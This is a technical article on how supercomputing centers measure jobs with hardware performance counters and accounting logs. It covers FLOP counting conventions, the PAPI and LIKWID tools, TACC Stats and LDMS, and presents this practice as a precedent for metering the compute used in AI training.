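# Hardware-counter monitoring of supercomputer jobs as a precedent for metering compute

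## What do supercomputing centers measure about a job, and for whom?

A supercomputer is a group of computers, called nodes, connected by a fast network and shared by many research groups. Each node has its own processors and memory. The centers that run these machines keep two kinds of records of their users' work. An accounting log records who held which nodes and for how long. Hardware performance counters, which are registers inside the processors, record part of what the nodes did in that time, such as the number of instructions or floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers that can have a fractional part) they completed. Centers have collected counter data on ordinary production work since the late 1980s.

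Supercomputing centers have long counted the operations of programs that other people wrote. That experience is relevant to some newer proposals for governing artificial intelligence, which depend on knowing how many operations a developer used to train a model.

### From allocation to accounting log

A research group usually begins by applying for an allocation, which is a budget of machine time. On XSEDE, through which the US National Science Foundation shared out time on research supercomputers, every user belonged to one or more projects, each with its own principal investigator (Browne, DeLeon and colleagues, 2014, *Comprehensive, open-source resource usage measurement and analysis for HPC systems*). To run a program, the user submits a script that states how many nodes the program needs and for how long. Each run is called a job. Software called the scheduler queues the jobs, gives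 each one its nodes when enough are free, and takes them back when the program ends or its time runs out. On large machines a job commonly gets whole nodes, which nobody else can use during the run.

The scheduler writes one record when a job starts and another when it ends. *pbsacct* (Baer and Johnson, 2014) describes a database that two American centers filled from such records. The database's fields include the user, the project account, the list of nodes, the running time requested and used, the processor time, the memory and the exit status. It has no field for the amount of arithmetic the job performed.

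That is enough to run a very large machine. Kraken, a Cray system at the University of Tennessee, had 9,408 compute nodes with 12 processor cores each. Between February 2009 and April 2014 it ran 4.14 million jobs for 2,657 users in 1,119 project allocations, using 4.08 billion core-hours (a core-hour is one core held for one hour). The time records also affected how long users waited. Once a project had exceeded its allocation, its jobs dropped to the bottom of the queue, where they waited 17.7 hours on average, compared with 5.8 hours for projects still within theirs.

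The node-hour is the same kind of unit: one node held by a job for one hour, whatever the node does in that time. In 1999 a group from US national laboratories, universities and agencies tried to agree on how to judge the largest machines, and its members mostly defined utilization by the node-hours that jobs held. The Valuation Project Team's *Valuation of Ultra-Scale Computing Systems* (1999) states that this definition leaves out how busy the processors, memory or disks are. Once a job has a node, the whole node counts as used, so a program that waits all night for a disk uses as many node-hours as one that keeps every core busy all night.

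### Time held, operations performed, theoretical peak

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, so a number of FLOP is an amount of work. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. Engineers often write "flops" for both, which causes confusion. An old National Academies review of supercomputer metrics found that "megaflops" (millions of FLOP/s) was used for several quite different things, including the hardware's peak capability, and called for great restraint in using the term.

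Theoretical peak is the rate that a chip or node would reach if every floating-point unit were busy in every cycle. It comes from the design of the chip, and nobody has to run a program to find it. Take the IBM SP2 that NASA's Ames Research Center ran in the 1990s, whose workload Bergeron (1998) analyzed in *Measurement of a Scientific Workload using the IBM Hardware Performance Monitor*. Each node had one processor with a clock of 66.7 million cycles per second and two floating-point units. Each unit could complete one fused multiply-add per cycle, an instruction that multiplies and adds in one go and conventionally counts as two operations. The peak of a node was therefore

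66.7 million cycles/s × 2 units × 2 operations ≈ 267 million FLOP/s.

Suppose a job held 16 of these nodes for ten hours. The accounting log shows 160 node-hours. Multiplying that time by the peak rate gives about 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP, the most arithmetic the job could have done. Bergeron found that batch jobs longer than ten minutes averaged 19 million FLOP/s per node. At that rate, the job would have performed about 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP, or 7% of the maximum. The log and the chip's data sheet are enough to calculate the node-hours and the maximum for any job, but measuring the FLOP it actually performed requires counting operations, either inside the program, as some benchmarks do, or in the hardware.

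### Why processors have counters

Moore, Terpstra and Weaver define hardware performance counters as registers that count low-level events within the processor with minimal overhead. These events include clock cycles, completed instructions and cache misses (when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory because the data are not in its small, fast cache). Each processor family has its own counters, often with different names for the same event.

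Chip makers first built counters to debug their own designs, and programmers then began using them to tune code. A programmer usually runs the code under a profiling tool, which reads the counters often enough to show which parts waste time. Such detailed reading slows the program down, so people do it only while they are working on the code. Monitoring a whole supercomputer requires much coarser readings. On Blue Waters, a 27,648-node Cray machine at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, staff read ten kinds of counter once a minute on every node, and users did not have to change their programs. *Dynamic Model Specific Register (MSR) Data Collection as a System Service* (Bauer, Brandt and colleagues, 2016) presents this as a substantially different use of the same registers.

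No one designed the counters for billing. *Hardware Performance Counter Issues*, a catalog of faults encountered under Linux, reports that chip designers give the correctness of the counts a low priority. A programmer who wants to know which of two loops is slower can tolerate a count that is a few percent off, but a customer who pays by the count would probably tolerate less error.

### Who wanted the data

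Three groups asked the Blue Waters staff for different kinds of information. Funders wanted totals, such as the floating-point rate of the whole machine, to see how well their investment was being used. They had cared about measured rates from the start. Bauer, Hoefler and colleagues describe how the average measured rate of a suite of scientific applications served as a key test for accepting the machine from its manufacturer. A machine-wide total doesn't depend on whose job did the arithmetic.

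The support staff needed this information to find the applications and users that made poor use of their nodes, so that they could help them and get more work through the machine. The accounting log was little help, since the share of nodes in use can be high just because users request more than they need. A common fault was a badly configured launch. Each standard node had two processors with several groups of cores in each, and a user who misunderstood this layout could place all the work on one processor and leave the other idle. The log would show such a node as fully used, but counters read on each core would reveal the mistake.

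The scientists wanted to judge runs they had not profiled, and to see whether weeks of tuning had changed a code's efficiency in production. They also needed totals to forecast performance and report their usage to agencies.

German operators had arrived at a similar list ten years earlier. According to *Performance Monitoring* (Patra, Brehm and colleagues, 2006), the Leibniz-Rechenzentrum near Munich monitored its machines to find faults and bottlenecks, catch applications that slowed down other users' applications, and identify slow codes worth optimizing. It also used monitoring to guide procurement, because a center that knows what its users' programs do can choose realistic test programs for the next machine. Browne and colleagues make the same point about American centers, which buy most systems based on their performance for a projected mix of jobs and may then run a rather different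 mix.

Neither list includes charging or limits on the operations a user may perform. All of these purposes can be met despite a good deal of error and some missing data. If the monitoring loses a tenth of the jobs, the funders' average will barely change, and the support staff will still have plenty of slow programs to work on.

### From the Cray machines to TACC Stats

The Cray-1, from about 1976, had a counter for clock cycles, according to Computer Architecture Today, a blog for processor researchers. Its successor, the Cray X-MP, had a larger set of counters, which Cray called the hardware performance monitor. In *The characterization of two scientific workloads using the CRAY X-MP performance monitor*, Williams, Myers and Koskela (1990) used it to record weekend production work at two sites over several months.

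Many users at Argonne National Laboratory were ignoring the tuning tools. *New tools using the hardware performance monitor to help users tune programs* (1991) describes how staff from Argonne and Cray responded by changing the operating system to collect counter data for all processes and rate users and programs by floating-point speed. The staff then focused their tuning effort on the users and programs with the most to gain.

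These early machines were fairly efficient by later standards. The X-MP at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado had a peak of 941 million FLOP/s and averaged 225 million on the center's real workload, about a quarter of its peak, according to NCAR's *CRI Cray X-MP* page.

The measurements came closest to determining how much computing time people got at IDRIS, the French national center for scientific computing. From October 1994, its Cray C90 saved the counter values at the end of user programs, and the center kept the results for runs of more than 600 seconds. Gondet (1996) reports in *Automatic Performance Monitoring on YMP Family, Application at IDRIS/CNRS* that the scientists who allocated the center's time used a yearly assessment based on these data when setting each project's allocation. A code's measured performance could therefore affect its project's allocation,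 but only as evidence for the scientists to weigh, and the allocation itself was still in processor time.

Floating-point rates had to be interpreted with care. Gondet points out that a better algorithm may show a lower rate, because it needs fewer additions and multiplications to do the same work. Lattice-gas codes, which simulate fluids with logical and integer operations, had a floating-point rate of zero even when they ran well on the machine.

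NASA's SP2 was a cluster of 144 nodes with processors from IBM's workstation line. These processors had counters, but IBM did not distribute software for reading them. Jussi Maki of the Center for Scientific Computing in Finland wrote tools for this in 1995. Bill Saphir installed them at NASA with IBM's approval and extended them to cover individual jobs. One script then collected the counter values from all available nodes every 15 minutes, and others read them at the beginning and end of each batch job.

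From July 1996 to March 1997, the NASA system averaged 1.3 billion FLOP/s, about 3% of its peak. This was partly because jobs held the nodes only 64% of the time. If idle nodes did almost no arithmetic, the nodes in use must have run at roughly 5% of peak. The hardware doesn't fully explain this low rate, because it ran some programs much faster. A matrix multiplication small enough to fit in the processor's cache ran at 240 million FLOP/s on one node, 90% of peak. On Linpack, the equation-solving benchmark used to rank the world's fastest computers, TOP500 lists the system at 28.7 billion FLOP/s, or 67% of the 42.6 billion peak for 160 processors.

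| NASA Ames SP2 | Rate | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, one node | 240 million FLOP/s | 90% |
| Linpack, 160 processors | 28.7 billion FLOP/s | 67% |
| Best 15 minutes of production, 144 nodes | 5.7 billion FLOP/s | 15% |
| Nine-month average, 144 nodes | 1.3 billion FLOP/s | 3% |

The counters also revealed an unexpected problem with jobs on more than 64 nodes. These jobs performed badly, and in many of them the operating system was executing more instructions than the users' programs were. An accounting log would have shown the jobs making full use of their nodes. The programs had asked for more memory than the nodes had, so the machine was constantly moving data between memory and disk, which Bergeron confirmed by talking to the users.

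A hardware error prevented the monitoring from reporting divisions, which typically made up about 3% of the operations in NASA's workload. The 22 events that NASA had chosen to count also did not include time spent waiting for messages or disks, so Bergeron could seldom say why a given day was slow.

The Leibniz-Rechenzentrum did this sort of monitoring for longer, sampling all nodes of its Hitachi SR8000 every five minutes for four years and covering about 35,000 jobs. Its system automatically alerted users and support staff when an application fell below preset values. But by then many centers were moving to Linux clusters, which had poor tools for measuring resource use. Browne and colleagues describe centers with such clusters as "flying blind" because they noticed a misbehaving job only when it did egregious harm, and then had to diagnose it by hand.

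The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) developed TACC Stats, a small program that runs on every node and labels its counter readings with the job's number. Browne and colleagues analyzed its data on 521,010 jobs from June 2011 to January 2013 on Ranger, a machine with 3,936 nodes. By then TACC Stats was also running on Lonestar4, and data from Stampede followed in 2013. The software is now called HPCPerf Stats, and TACC's *HPCPerf Stats* page lists it as running on all of the center's systems and on several machines elsewhere. Every night the software flags jobs that left nodes idle, used the wrong network, slowed down drastically or showed signs of low efficiency, and the center's consultants decide what to do about them.

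## How does a processor counter yield a count of floating-point operations?

A programmable counter in a processor is a pair of registers. Software writes a number into the first, the control register, to choose an event, and the second increases whenever that event happens. Converting the second register's value into a job's count of floating-point operations (FLOP) takes some arithmetic and several conventions, which differ between chips.

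### One reading, step by step

The AMD processors in Blue Waters had a design called Interlagos, with six of these register pairs on every core. Linux makes each core's registers available as a file. A monitoring program with the right permissions can set up a counter by writing to one position in this file, and get the count by reading the next position. The procedure that Bauer and colleagues describe comes down to five steps:

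1. Write the code of the chosen event to the control register.
2. Read the paired register and note the time.
3. Read it again later (on Blue Waters, after 60 seconds).
4. Subtract the first reading from the second.
5. Divide the difference by the elapsed time.

Suppose the register on one core holds 8.40 × 10^12 at noon and 8.46 × 10^12 a minute later. The core performed 6 × 10^10 floating-point operations in that minute, an average of 1 billion FLOP/s. A single reading is of little use because the counter may have started long before the job did. The register also restarts from zero after reaching its maximum, so the software has to correct for this if the second reading is smaller than the first.

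Adding up the counter differences for all of a job's cores and minutes gives its total FLOP. To get the rate of the whole job, the software adds up the rates of its cores. On a 100-node run of NWChem, a chemistry package, this rate averaged 971 billion FLOP/s, or 9.7 billion per node.

A one-minute average doesn't show how the rate varied within that minute. A program that computes for 30 seconds and then waits for 30 seconds has the same average as one that runs steadily at half the speed. The difference matters to a programmer tuning a loop, but it doesn't affect the total operation count.

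Users of Blue Waters could run their own profiling tools, which use the same registers as the monitoring software and may set them to count something else. The monitoring software therefore checks the control register before each reading. If the register doesn't hold the expected value, the software records a zero instead of a count of some unknown event.

### The control word 0x43ff03

To count floating-point operations on Interlagos, the software writes 0x43ff03 to the control register. The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number, in which each digit stands for four bits. The number has three parts:

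| Part | Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 03 | 0–7 | The event: retired floating-point operations |
| ff | 8–15 | The unit mask: include all eight kinds of operation |
| 43 | 16–23 | Count in both user programs and the operating system (bits 16 and 17), and switch the counter on (bit 22) |

The control word is 4,456,195 in decimal. The monitoring software stored this number beside the counts so that an analyst could later work out which event had been counted.

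"Retired" means that the processor has finished an instruction and kept its result. Processors often start instructions before it is certain that the program needs them, and discard the results if it doesn't. AMD's manual for this processor family (2013) also lists an event for operations sent to the floating-point pipelines. That event includes discarded work and instructions that merely move data, so AMD warns that it is unsuitable for measuring floating-point rates. Someone who chose it because of its name would get a plausible number that was too high.

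Each bit of the unit mask switches the counting of one kind of operation on or off. Four of the bits are for double precision (64-bit numbers) and four for single precision (32-bit numbers). Within each precision, one bit covers additions and subtractions, one covers multiplications, one covers divisions and square roots, and one covers multiply-adds. With all eight bits on, the mask is ff. The mask f0 would count only double-precision operations and make the control word 0x43f003.

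A fused multiply-add (FMA) raises the count by two, in line with the convention for theoretical peak. If it raised the count by only one, a program that ran nothing but FMAs at full speed would appear to reach half of peak. A division counts as one operation, although it keeps the hardware busy for much longer than an addition does.

The mask ff also combines single- and double-precision operations into one count, which can't be separated afterwards. A chip like Interlagos can do about twice as many operations per second in single precision as in double, so the same count can represent quite different fractions of peak. A core can't count the two precisions separately at the same time, because AMD allows this event in only one of the six register pairs.

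### Chips that count instructions

The Interlagos counter went up by the number of floating-point operations. According to Jagode, Danalis and colleagues (2025), in *Advancements of PAPI for the exascale generation*, most modern systems have events for floating-point instructions but not for operations. The two counts differ greatly because a vector instruction does the same arithmetic on several numbers at once. A 512-bit vector holds eight double-precision or sixteen single-precision numbers, so one instruction may perform sixteen additions.

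Software therefore has to count each type of instruction separately and give it a weight:

operations = sum over event types of (count × operations per instruction)

Intel's Skylake server processors have separate events for scalar instructions, which work on one number at a time, and for vector instructions of each width. The developers of PAPI, a widely used counter library, give the weights for double precision as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Suppose that a core shows the following counts after two seconds:

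| Double-precision instructions | Count | Weight | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 100 million | 1 | 100 million |
| 128-bit vector | 50 million | 2 | 100 million |
| 256-bit vector | 200 million | 4 | 800 million |
| 512-bit vector | 300 million | 8 | 2,400 million |
| Total | 650 million | | 3,400 million |

The core performed 3.4 billion operations, or 1.7 billion FLOP/s. Without the weights, the result would be less than a fifth of that.

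On Skylake, an FMA instruction raises its counter by two. A 512-bit double-precision FMA performs eight multiplications and eight additions, and the formula correctly gives 2 × 8 = 16 operations. An analyst who doubled the FMAs again would overcount. An analyst also can't tell from these events how many of the instructions were FMAs, because one FMA raises the counter by the same amount as two additions.

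Some IBM POWER processors sort instructions by the number of operations they perform (one, two, four or eight), so each event's name includes its weight. Some newer Intel cores have an event that applies the weights in hardware, as Interlagos did.

Processors also differ somewhat in what they count as an operation. IBM's event for one-operation instructions includes comparisons, absolute values and changes of sign. Intel's events include taking the minimum or maximum of two numbers. AMD's list of eight kinds of operation for Interlagos mentions none of these. Two processors could therefore give somewhat different totals for the same program, even with perfect counters. The gap is probably small for programs that mostly multiply and add, but a rule that set a limit in FLOP would have to specify which operations count.

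### PAPI: one name for many events

Each generation of x86 processors (the family that includes most Intel and AMD server chips) has its own list of events, with only a few in common (Röhl, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2017, *Validation of hardware events for successful performance pattern identification*). A tool written for one generation may find the wrong event, or nothing, on the next. On Blue Waters, writing a bad value to these registers could also crash a node, so the staff normally selected events by name and let the software look up the codes in a configuration file. They chose the names to match PAPI's.

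PAPI (Performance Application Programming Interface) is a library that a group at the University of Tennessee maintains. A program calls PAPI with the name of a portable event, such as PAPI_FP_OPS for the number of floating-point operations. PAPI looks up the corresponding events on the chip, called native events, sets up the counters and returns the result. Many profiling tools, including Cray's, read counters through PAPI instead of using their own code for each chip.

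For some portable events the library needs a formula. A manual page that Debian distributes gives an example for Intel's Nehalem processors, where PAPI calculates single-precision operations as

N0 + 3 × N1

N0 is the number of single-precision instructions, both scalar and vector, and N1 is the number of vector instructions. A vector instruction on this chip does four single-precision operations. N0 counts one of them, and the formula adds the other three. But the name of the native event behind N1 doesn't specify a precision. If that event also counts double-precision vector instructions, the formula is right only for programs that don't use them.

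Vendors' descriptions of native events are often unclear and sometimes wrong, so the PAPI team also works out the formulas by experiment. Jagode and colleagues describe a set of small test programs, each of which mainly uses one feature of the processor. For floating-point work there are sixteen combinations: scalar instructions and three vector widths, with and without FMA, in single and double precision. The team runs the tests and records the native events. Each event gives a column of numbers, one for each test, and together the columns form a matrix A. The team also knows how many operations each test performs, and writes these numbers as a vector b. The weights are then the solution x of the equation

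A x = b

On Skylake, the solution for double precision should be 1, 2, 4 and 8 for the four events in the table above, and zero for all other events.

Solving the equation directly doesn't work. Some columns are combinations of others, so there is no unique solution. Noise in the measurements can hide real relationships and create false ones. Some events also happen far more often than others, so ordinary methods pick irrelevant ones. The team reduced the noise and used special matrix methods to find the relevant events. It used results from Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, to define portable events for that machine's processor.

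A portable name can't supply information that the chip doesn't collect. For AMD's Zen processors, CentOS's *papi zen.patch* maps three PAPI names, for all operations, double-precision operations and single-precision operations, to the same native event, which doesn't distinguish between precisions. A program that works entirely in single precision will therefore show the same large number under "double precision" as under "single precision". Intel's Haswell processors lack the events needed even for a full count.

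### LIKWID: ready-made groups and pinning

PAPI is mainly for people who write tools. LIKWID ("Like I Knew What I'm Doing") is a set of command-line programs from the computing center in Erlangen, Germany, for people who want to measure a program without changing it. Treibig, Hager and Wellein (2010) explain in *LIKWID* that scientists often want only a rough overview of their code's performance, and that most tuning tools take a lot of experience to use.

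LIKWID has predefined groups of events, each with the formulas to turn the counts into useful quantities. For instance, the group FLOPS_DP gives the rate of double-precision operations, and MEM gives the memory bandwidth. The user names a group and a program. LIKWID sets up the registers, runs the program, reads the counters and prints the results. In one early example, a core of an Intel Core 2 processor completed 8.192 million vector instructions, each with two double-precision operations, in 0.0100882 seconds. This works out as

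8.192 million × 2 ÷ 0.0100882 s ≈ 1,624 million FLOP/s.

*Measuring hardware performance counters on ARCHER2 using LIKWID* (Proeme and Belikov, 2025) reports a longer run, made on ARCHER2, a British national supercomputer with AMD Zen 2 processors. The run used CP2K, a program that simulates molecules and materials, as four processes on two nodes. The counter for the first process recorded 379,776,213,171 operations in 148.714 seconds, or about 2,554 million FLOP/s. All four processes together performed 1.47 × 10^12 operations. LIKWID labels these rates "DP", for double precision, but on this chip the event it uses counts floating-point operations of every precision. The label is therefore correct only if the program worked in double precision, which the user has to know.

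LIKWID counts all events on a core, whichever program caused them, whereas most profiling tools count events for a process, wherever it runs. If the operating system moves part of a program to another core during the run, LIKWID would miss the operations on the new core or include another program's operations on the old one. Users avoid this by pinning, or tying, each thread (a part of a program that can run at the same time as other parts) to a particular core. The tool likwid-pin does this from outside the program by intercepting the call that creates a new thread and assigning the thread to the next core on the user's list.

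Counting by core also has the advantage that it can cover a whole node. Treibig and colleagues note that if the user selects all of the node's cores and gives LIKWID a program that only waits, LIKWID records the work of all the other programs on the node. If one job has the node to itself, nearly all of that work belongs to the job, so this method suits a center that wants to monitor programs it didn't write.

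### Support for GPUs

Graphics processors (GPUs), which now do much of the arithmetic in supercomputers and nearly all of it in AI training, have counters too. The PAPI library can read them on AMD, Intel and Nvidia GPUs, but it needs different software from each vendor. The events that can be counted on AMD's GPUs include fused multiply-add (FMA) operations for various number formats.

Jagode and colleagues describe two ways of reading the counters on AMD and Intel GPUs. Software can read them at any time, or it can get separate counts for each kernel (a function that runs on the GPU) once that kernel finishes. To keep the counts separate, the vendor's software runs kernels one after another even if they could have overlapped. A programmer may accept the delay while tuning, but it could slow down production jobs.

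In June 2025, *Announcing PAPI 7.2.0 Release* (Jagode, 2025) presented the first portable event names for a device other than a CPU, starting with Nvidia's GPUs. The release also had a new component for AMD GPUs. That September, Kaufmann reported that the older AMD component no longer compiled with AMD's latest GPU software (*ROCm component with ROCm 7.0*, 2025). Jagode replied that AMD had changed the underlying interface and that users should switch to the new component. Version 7.2.0 was still reaching users a year later, when Oracle (2026) added it to its version of Linux.

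LIKWID has followed a similar path. It gained Nvidia support in version 5.0.0 (FAU, *New major release LIKWID 5.0.0*) and AMD support in version 5.3.0 (FAU, *New LIKWID release 5.3.0*). In both cases, users at first had to edit a program's source code to mark the part they wanted to measure. Version 5.5.0, announced in November 2025, added a wrapper mode for GPUs, in which the user starts a program through LIKWID and doesn't have to edit the code (Gruber, 2025, *New LIKWID version 5.5.0*). This version can also measure the energy that Nvidia GPUs use. SourceForge (2025) lists a later version, 5.5.1.

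### More events than registers

A processor can count many kinds of event, but only a few at a time. On Skylake, this limit prevents a complete count of floating-point operations when hyper-threading, which lets a core run two threads at once, is on. When a user asked for PAPI_FP_OPS on that chip, a PAPI developer replied that there were only four general-purpose counters and that the double-precision formula used them all. Single precision needs another four, and a core has eight counters only when hyper-threading is off. The developer also refused to report the double-precision count as the total, and expected that doing so would bring more than 50 emails from users saying the count was wrong.

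On AMD's Zen 2, the floating-point event takes up two of the six general-purpose counters because the number of operations can rise by more in one cycle than a single counter can add. LIKWID's FLOPS_DP group uses another two for instructions and clock cycles, which leaves two for other events.

Programmers can get around the limit by running the same program several times and counting different events each time. A center can't rerun all its users' jobs, but it could switch each counter between events during the job, which is called multiplexing. If a counter spends a quarter of its time on each of four events, the software multiplies each count by four. The result is an estimate, and it may be far off if the program behaved differently while the counter was counting another event. Treibig and colleagues warn of large statistical errors in short measurements.

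The Blue Waters staff considered sampling more events for shorter periods, but chose a fixed set of ten that used every available register:

| Where the counters are | Events |
|---|---|
| On each core | Clock cycles; completed instructions; floating-point operations; vector instructions; misses in the first-level data cache; misses in the table that translates memory addresses |
| On each shared third-level cache | Cache misses |
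| On each memory controller | Prefetch requests; read requests; writes |

To add an event, the staff would have had to drop one of these.

Only one of the ten counts floating-point operations. Most of the others help explain why that count is high or low, which the support staff needed to know. For example, a miss in the third-level cache usually makes the processor fetch 64 bytes from memory. If eight cores that share a cache together have 100 million misses per second, they read about 6.4 billion bytes per second, a quarter of the 25.6 billion that their memory could deliver. If the same cores perform 3.2 billion FLOP/s, their arithmetic intensity is 0.5 operations per byte read. A program with an intensity this low may be waiting for data, and faster arithmetic units wouldn't help it much.

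Bauer and colleagues point out that this calculation assumes the data come from the memory nearest to the cores. If the data come from another part of the node, the software attributes the traffic to the wrong memory and may count it twice. The chip can count other events that would reveal this, but the staff had no registers left for them.

A center that wanted only a record of operations performed could give up the cache and memory events. On Interlagos, it would need one register per core. On a Skylake machine with hyper-threading, it would need all four general-purpose counters to count double-precision operations and would still have no continuous count of single-precision operations.

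## How is every job on a machine monitored without its user's help?

A programmer who measures a program with PAPI or LIKWID decides when to start and read the counters. Most users of a shared machine never do this, so a center that wants data on every job has to take the readings itself. The center can use the scheduler for this because every job passes through it. On each of a job's nodes, the scheduler can run a script supplied by the center, called the prolog, just before the job starts and another, called the epilog, just after it ends.

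### One job under TACC Stats

Evans, Barth and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Resource Use Monitoring for HPC Systems with TACC Stats*, describe the software as it worked in 2014 on Stampede and Lonestar, two machines at TACC, the Texas center that developed it. The part that takes the readings is a 400-kilobyte program called monitor. Suppose a user submits a three-hour job on 32 nodes. On each node, the following happens:

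1. The prolog runs monitor, which programs the counters and records their first values. This takes about a second.
2. The standard Unix timer, cron, runs monitor every ten minutes. Each reading takes about half a second.
3. The epilog runs monitor one last time.
4. At every reading, monitor adds the values to a text file on the node, with the job's number and the time.
5. Once a day, the node starts a new file and sends the old one to central storage.
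6. A second program, pickler, sorts all the nodes' files into one record per job.

The job in this example would produce about 20 readings on each node, or 640 in all. The user doesn't have to change their program or know that monitor exists. The center can install the same copy of monitor on nodes with different processors, because monitor checks the processor's model first and skips any device it doesn't find.

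Cron may start late on a busy node, so the nodes' readings can differ slightly in timing. Pickler aligns them by finding the node with the median number of readings and moving the other nodes' readings to the nearest of that node's times. This slightly changes when the work appears to have happened, but it should hardly affect a job's total, which depends on the first and last readings.

Readings between the start and end of a job show whether a node went idle or slowed down partway through. They also help correct for counters that restart from zero. Pickler can correct for one restart between two readings but not for several, and Evans and colleagues calculated that none of their counters could restart more than once in ten minutes. A center that read the counters only at the start and end of a two-day job would need to be sure that none could restart more than once in two days.

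*Enabling Comprehensive Data-Driven System Management for Large Computational Facilities*, by Browne, DeLeon and colleagues, explains that TACC Stats programs the counters only at the start of a job. If a user's own profiling tool changes them later, TACC Stats leaves the new settings in place and ignores those counters when it takes its readings every ten minutes.

### What the readings cost the job

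Evans and colleagues estimate that monitoring takes less than 0.1% of a job's time. A half-second reading every 600 seconds takes 0.083% of the time, so the estimate holds for long jobs. A one-hour job has a one-second reading at the start, five half-second readings during the run and another at the end. Together they take 4 seconds, or 0.11% of the hour, though the first and last readings take place while the user's program isn't running.

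The program may lose much less than this. A Stampede node had 16 cores, and if a reading keeps only one of them busy, the node loses about 0.005% of its processor time. But in many parallel programs, all the processes wait for the slowest one at every step, so a pause on one core can hold up the whole job. If the nodes take their readings at different moments, the job may pause several times per round. The slowdown therefore depends on the program, and a center can measure it only by running real programs with and without monitoring.

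In *Monitoring and Analyzing Job Performance Using Resource Utilization Reporting (RUR)*, Su, Baer and colleagues tested whether RUR slows applications down. RUR is Cray's monitoring software, and it takes readings only before and after each run of an application. On a small Cray machine in Tennessee, they used six benchmarks from three chemistry and molecular-simulation packages, each at two sizes. They ran the benchmarks repeatedly for 36 hours with RUR on and then for 36 hours with it off. In eight of the twelve comparisons, the average run was slightly faster with RUR on. The largest slowdown was 1.4%, from 88.49 to 89.73 seconds.

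Su and colleagues conclude that RUR has no negative effect, because the differences are within the spread of individual runs. That is a weak test, because each of the two averages behind the 1.4% comes from more than 200 runs, and a gap that size between them is very unlikely to be chance. But another benchmark was faster with RUR on, by a margin just as unlikely to be chance, and RUR can hardly have sped it up, so something else probably changed between the two periods. The results make a large slowdown unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one for some programs.

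### From daily files to a message queue

Under the 2014 design, staff learned about a wasteful job up to a day later, often after it had finished. A later version sends readings out immediately. In the software's README, Harrell, Li and colleagues describe a daemon (a program that runs permanently in the background) on each node that sends every reading over the machine's administrative network to RabbitMQ, a message queue. RabbitMQ holds the messages until another program collects and stores them. Scheduled tasks then process the readings into a PostgreSQL database behind the center's monitoring website. *xsede stats*, a version of the package with both designs, let a center either copy files every 24 hours or run the daemon.

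The scheduler's scripts do less in this version. The prolog writes the job's number into a small file on each node, and the epilog replaces the number with a dash. The daemon uses this file to label its readings, which it typically takes every five minutes and at the start and end of each job.

The daemon also uses less processor time. At one reading per second, it uses 3% of one core, or 0.03 seconds per reading. At one reading every five minutes, it would use 0.01% of one core.

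The daemon's readings contain a job number but not the project charged for the job. The center supplies that information separately, in a daily file that lists each job's user, account, start and end times, and nodes. TACC's instructions for the renamed software, HPCPerf Stats, still include a tool that gets these records from sacct, the accounting command of the widely used scheduler Slurm.

In 2014, the website's database held five metrics for each successful production job longer than an hour:

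- the average number of clock cycles per instruction
- the average memory bandwidth
- a measure of whether nodes were idle
- a measure of whether activity suddenly jumped or collapsed
- the highest memory use

None of these is a FLOP rate. Stampede's processors could count one floating-point instruction many times, so the staff used those counts only as a rough sign of whether a program used vector instructions. Browne and colleagues used the FLOP rate as one of eight key metrics to describe jobs on the older Ranger, which had different processors. TACC's page on HPCPerf Stats also shows average floating-point rates for runs of a weather model on Stampede, so the center calculated them for some purposes.

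### 27,648 nodes once a minute

Blue Waters used the Lightweight Distributed Metric Service (LDMS), which Sandia National Laboratories developed to monitor large machines continuously. *Large-scale Persistent Numerical Data Source Monitoring System Experiences* (Brandt, Gentile and colleagues, 2016) describes its first two years there.

An LDMS daemon on each node takes a reading once a minute and keeps only the latest one in memory. Four other computers, called aggregators, fetch the readings directly from the nodes' memory over the machine's fast network, without using the nodes' processors. Each aggregator normally serves about 7,000 nodes and can take over another 7,000 if a partner fails. This design puts nearly all the work on computers that don't run users' programs. Brandt and colleagues cite earlier tests that found no statistically significant slowdown. Bauer and colleagues had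 not yet repeated those tests in full after adding the hardware counters, which raised the number of values per node from about 200 to 400.

At first, each daemon's schedule depended on when it had started. The readings from 10,000 nodes were spread over the whole minute, so analysts couldn't see the state of the whole machine at any one moment. The developers then made all the daemons take readings at the same time by their own clocks, and the readings came within 4 milliseconds of each other.

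The counters produced about 93 GB of raw data a day, on top of 55 GB from other sources. With 27,648 nodes and 1,440 minutes in a day, there were about 40 million readings, so each one took up

93 × 10^9 bytes ÷ (27,648 × 1,440) ≈ 2,300 bytes.

This is about 12 characters for each of the 200 added values, most of which were separate counts for each core. The counters alone produced 3.4 MB per node per day, compared with 0.5 MB for everything that TACC Stats recorded on Ranger.

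The staff couldn't keep all of this in an ordinary database, so they wrote the full record to text files on the machine's main storage system. One long-term study involved processing more than 60 TB of these files. For quick queries, the staff calculated rates for the most useful quantities as the data passed through the aggregators, and kept a few days of these rates in a database. Outside researchers can now download the monitoring data, including the counter readings, through NCSA's *Blue Waters Data Sets*.

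A center that wanted only the number of operations could store far less data by adding up the differences between counter readings and keeping one total per job.

Monitoring on Blue Waters did need a user's help in at least one case. An application tried to use all 256 of a node's network connections of a certain type. LDMS also needed one, so the application failed whenever LDMS was running, and the staff had to ask the user to change the code.

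### Matching readings to jobs

An LDMS reading from Blue Waters includes the node's number and the time, but no job number. To find a job's readings, an analyst looks up the job in the scheduler's log and selects the readings that came from its nodes while it was running.

Suppose the log shows that a job held nodes 17 and 18 from 12:00:40 to 14:10:20, and the nodes took readings every minute, on the minute. The first reading during the job is at 12:01:00 and the last at 14:10:00. Subtracting the first from the last gives the operations in 7,740 of the job's 7,780 seconds, missing about 0.5%. The analyst could use the readings just before and after the job instead, but their difference might include another job's work. Up to a minute can be missing at each end, which hardly matters for a ten-hour job but could be over a third of a five-minute one. TACC Stats avoids this error by taking its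 first and last readings in the prolog and epilog.

This method also relies on accurate clocks. Brandt and colleagues found nodes whose clocks had run ahead by more than a minute before someone reset them. Such a node has two sets of readings for the same period, and an analyst can't tell afterwards which set has the right times.

On Blue Waters, the epilog also restored the standard counter settings in case the user had changed them. According to the LDMS manual, OVIS-HPC's *ldms sampler msr interlagos*, this script waits for the reset to finish, up to a time limit, because a late reset could overwrite settings chosen by the next job.

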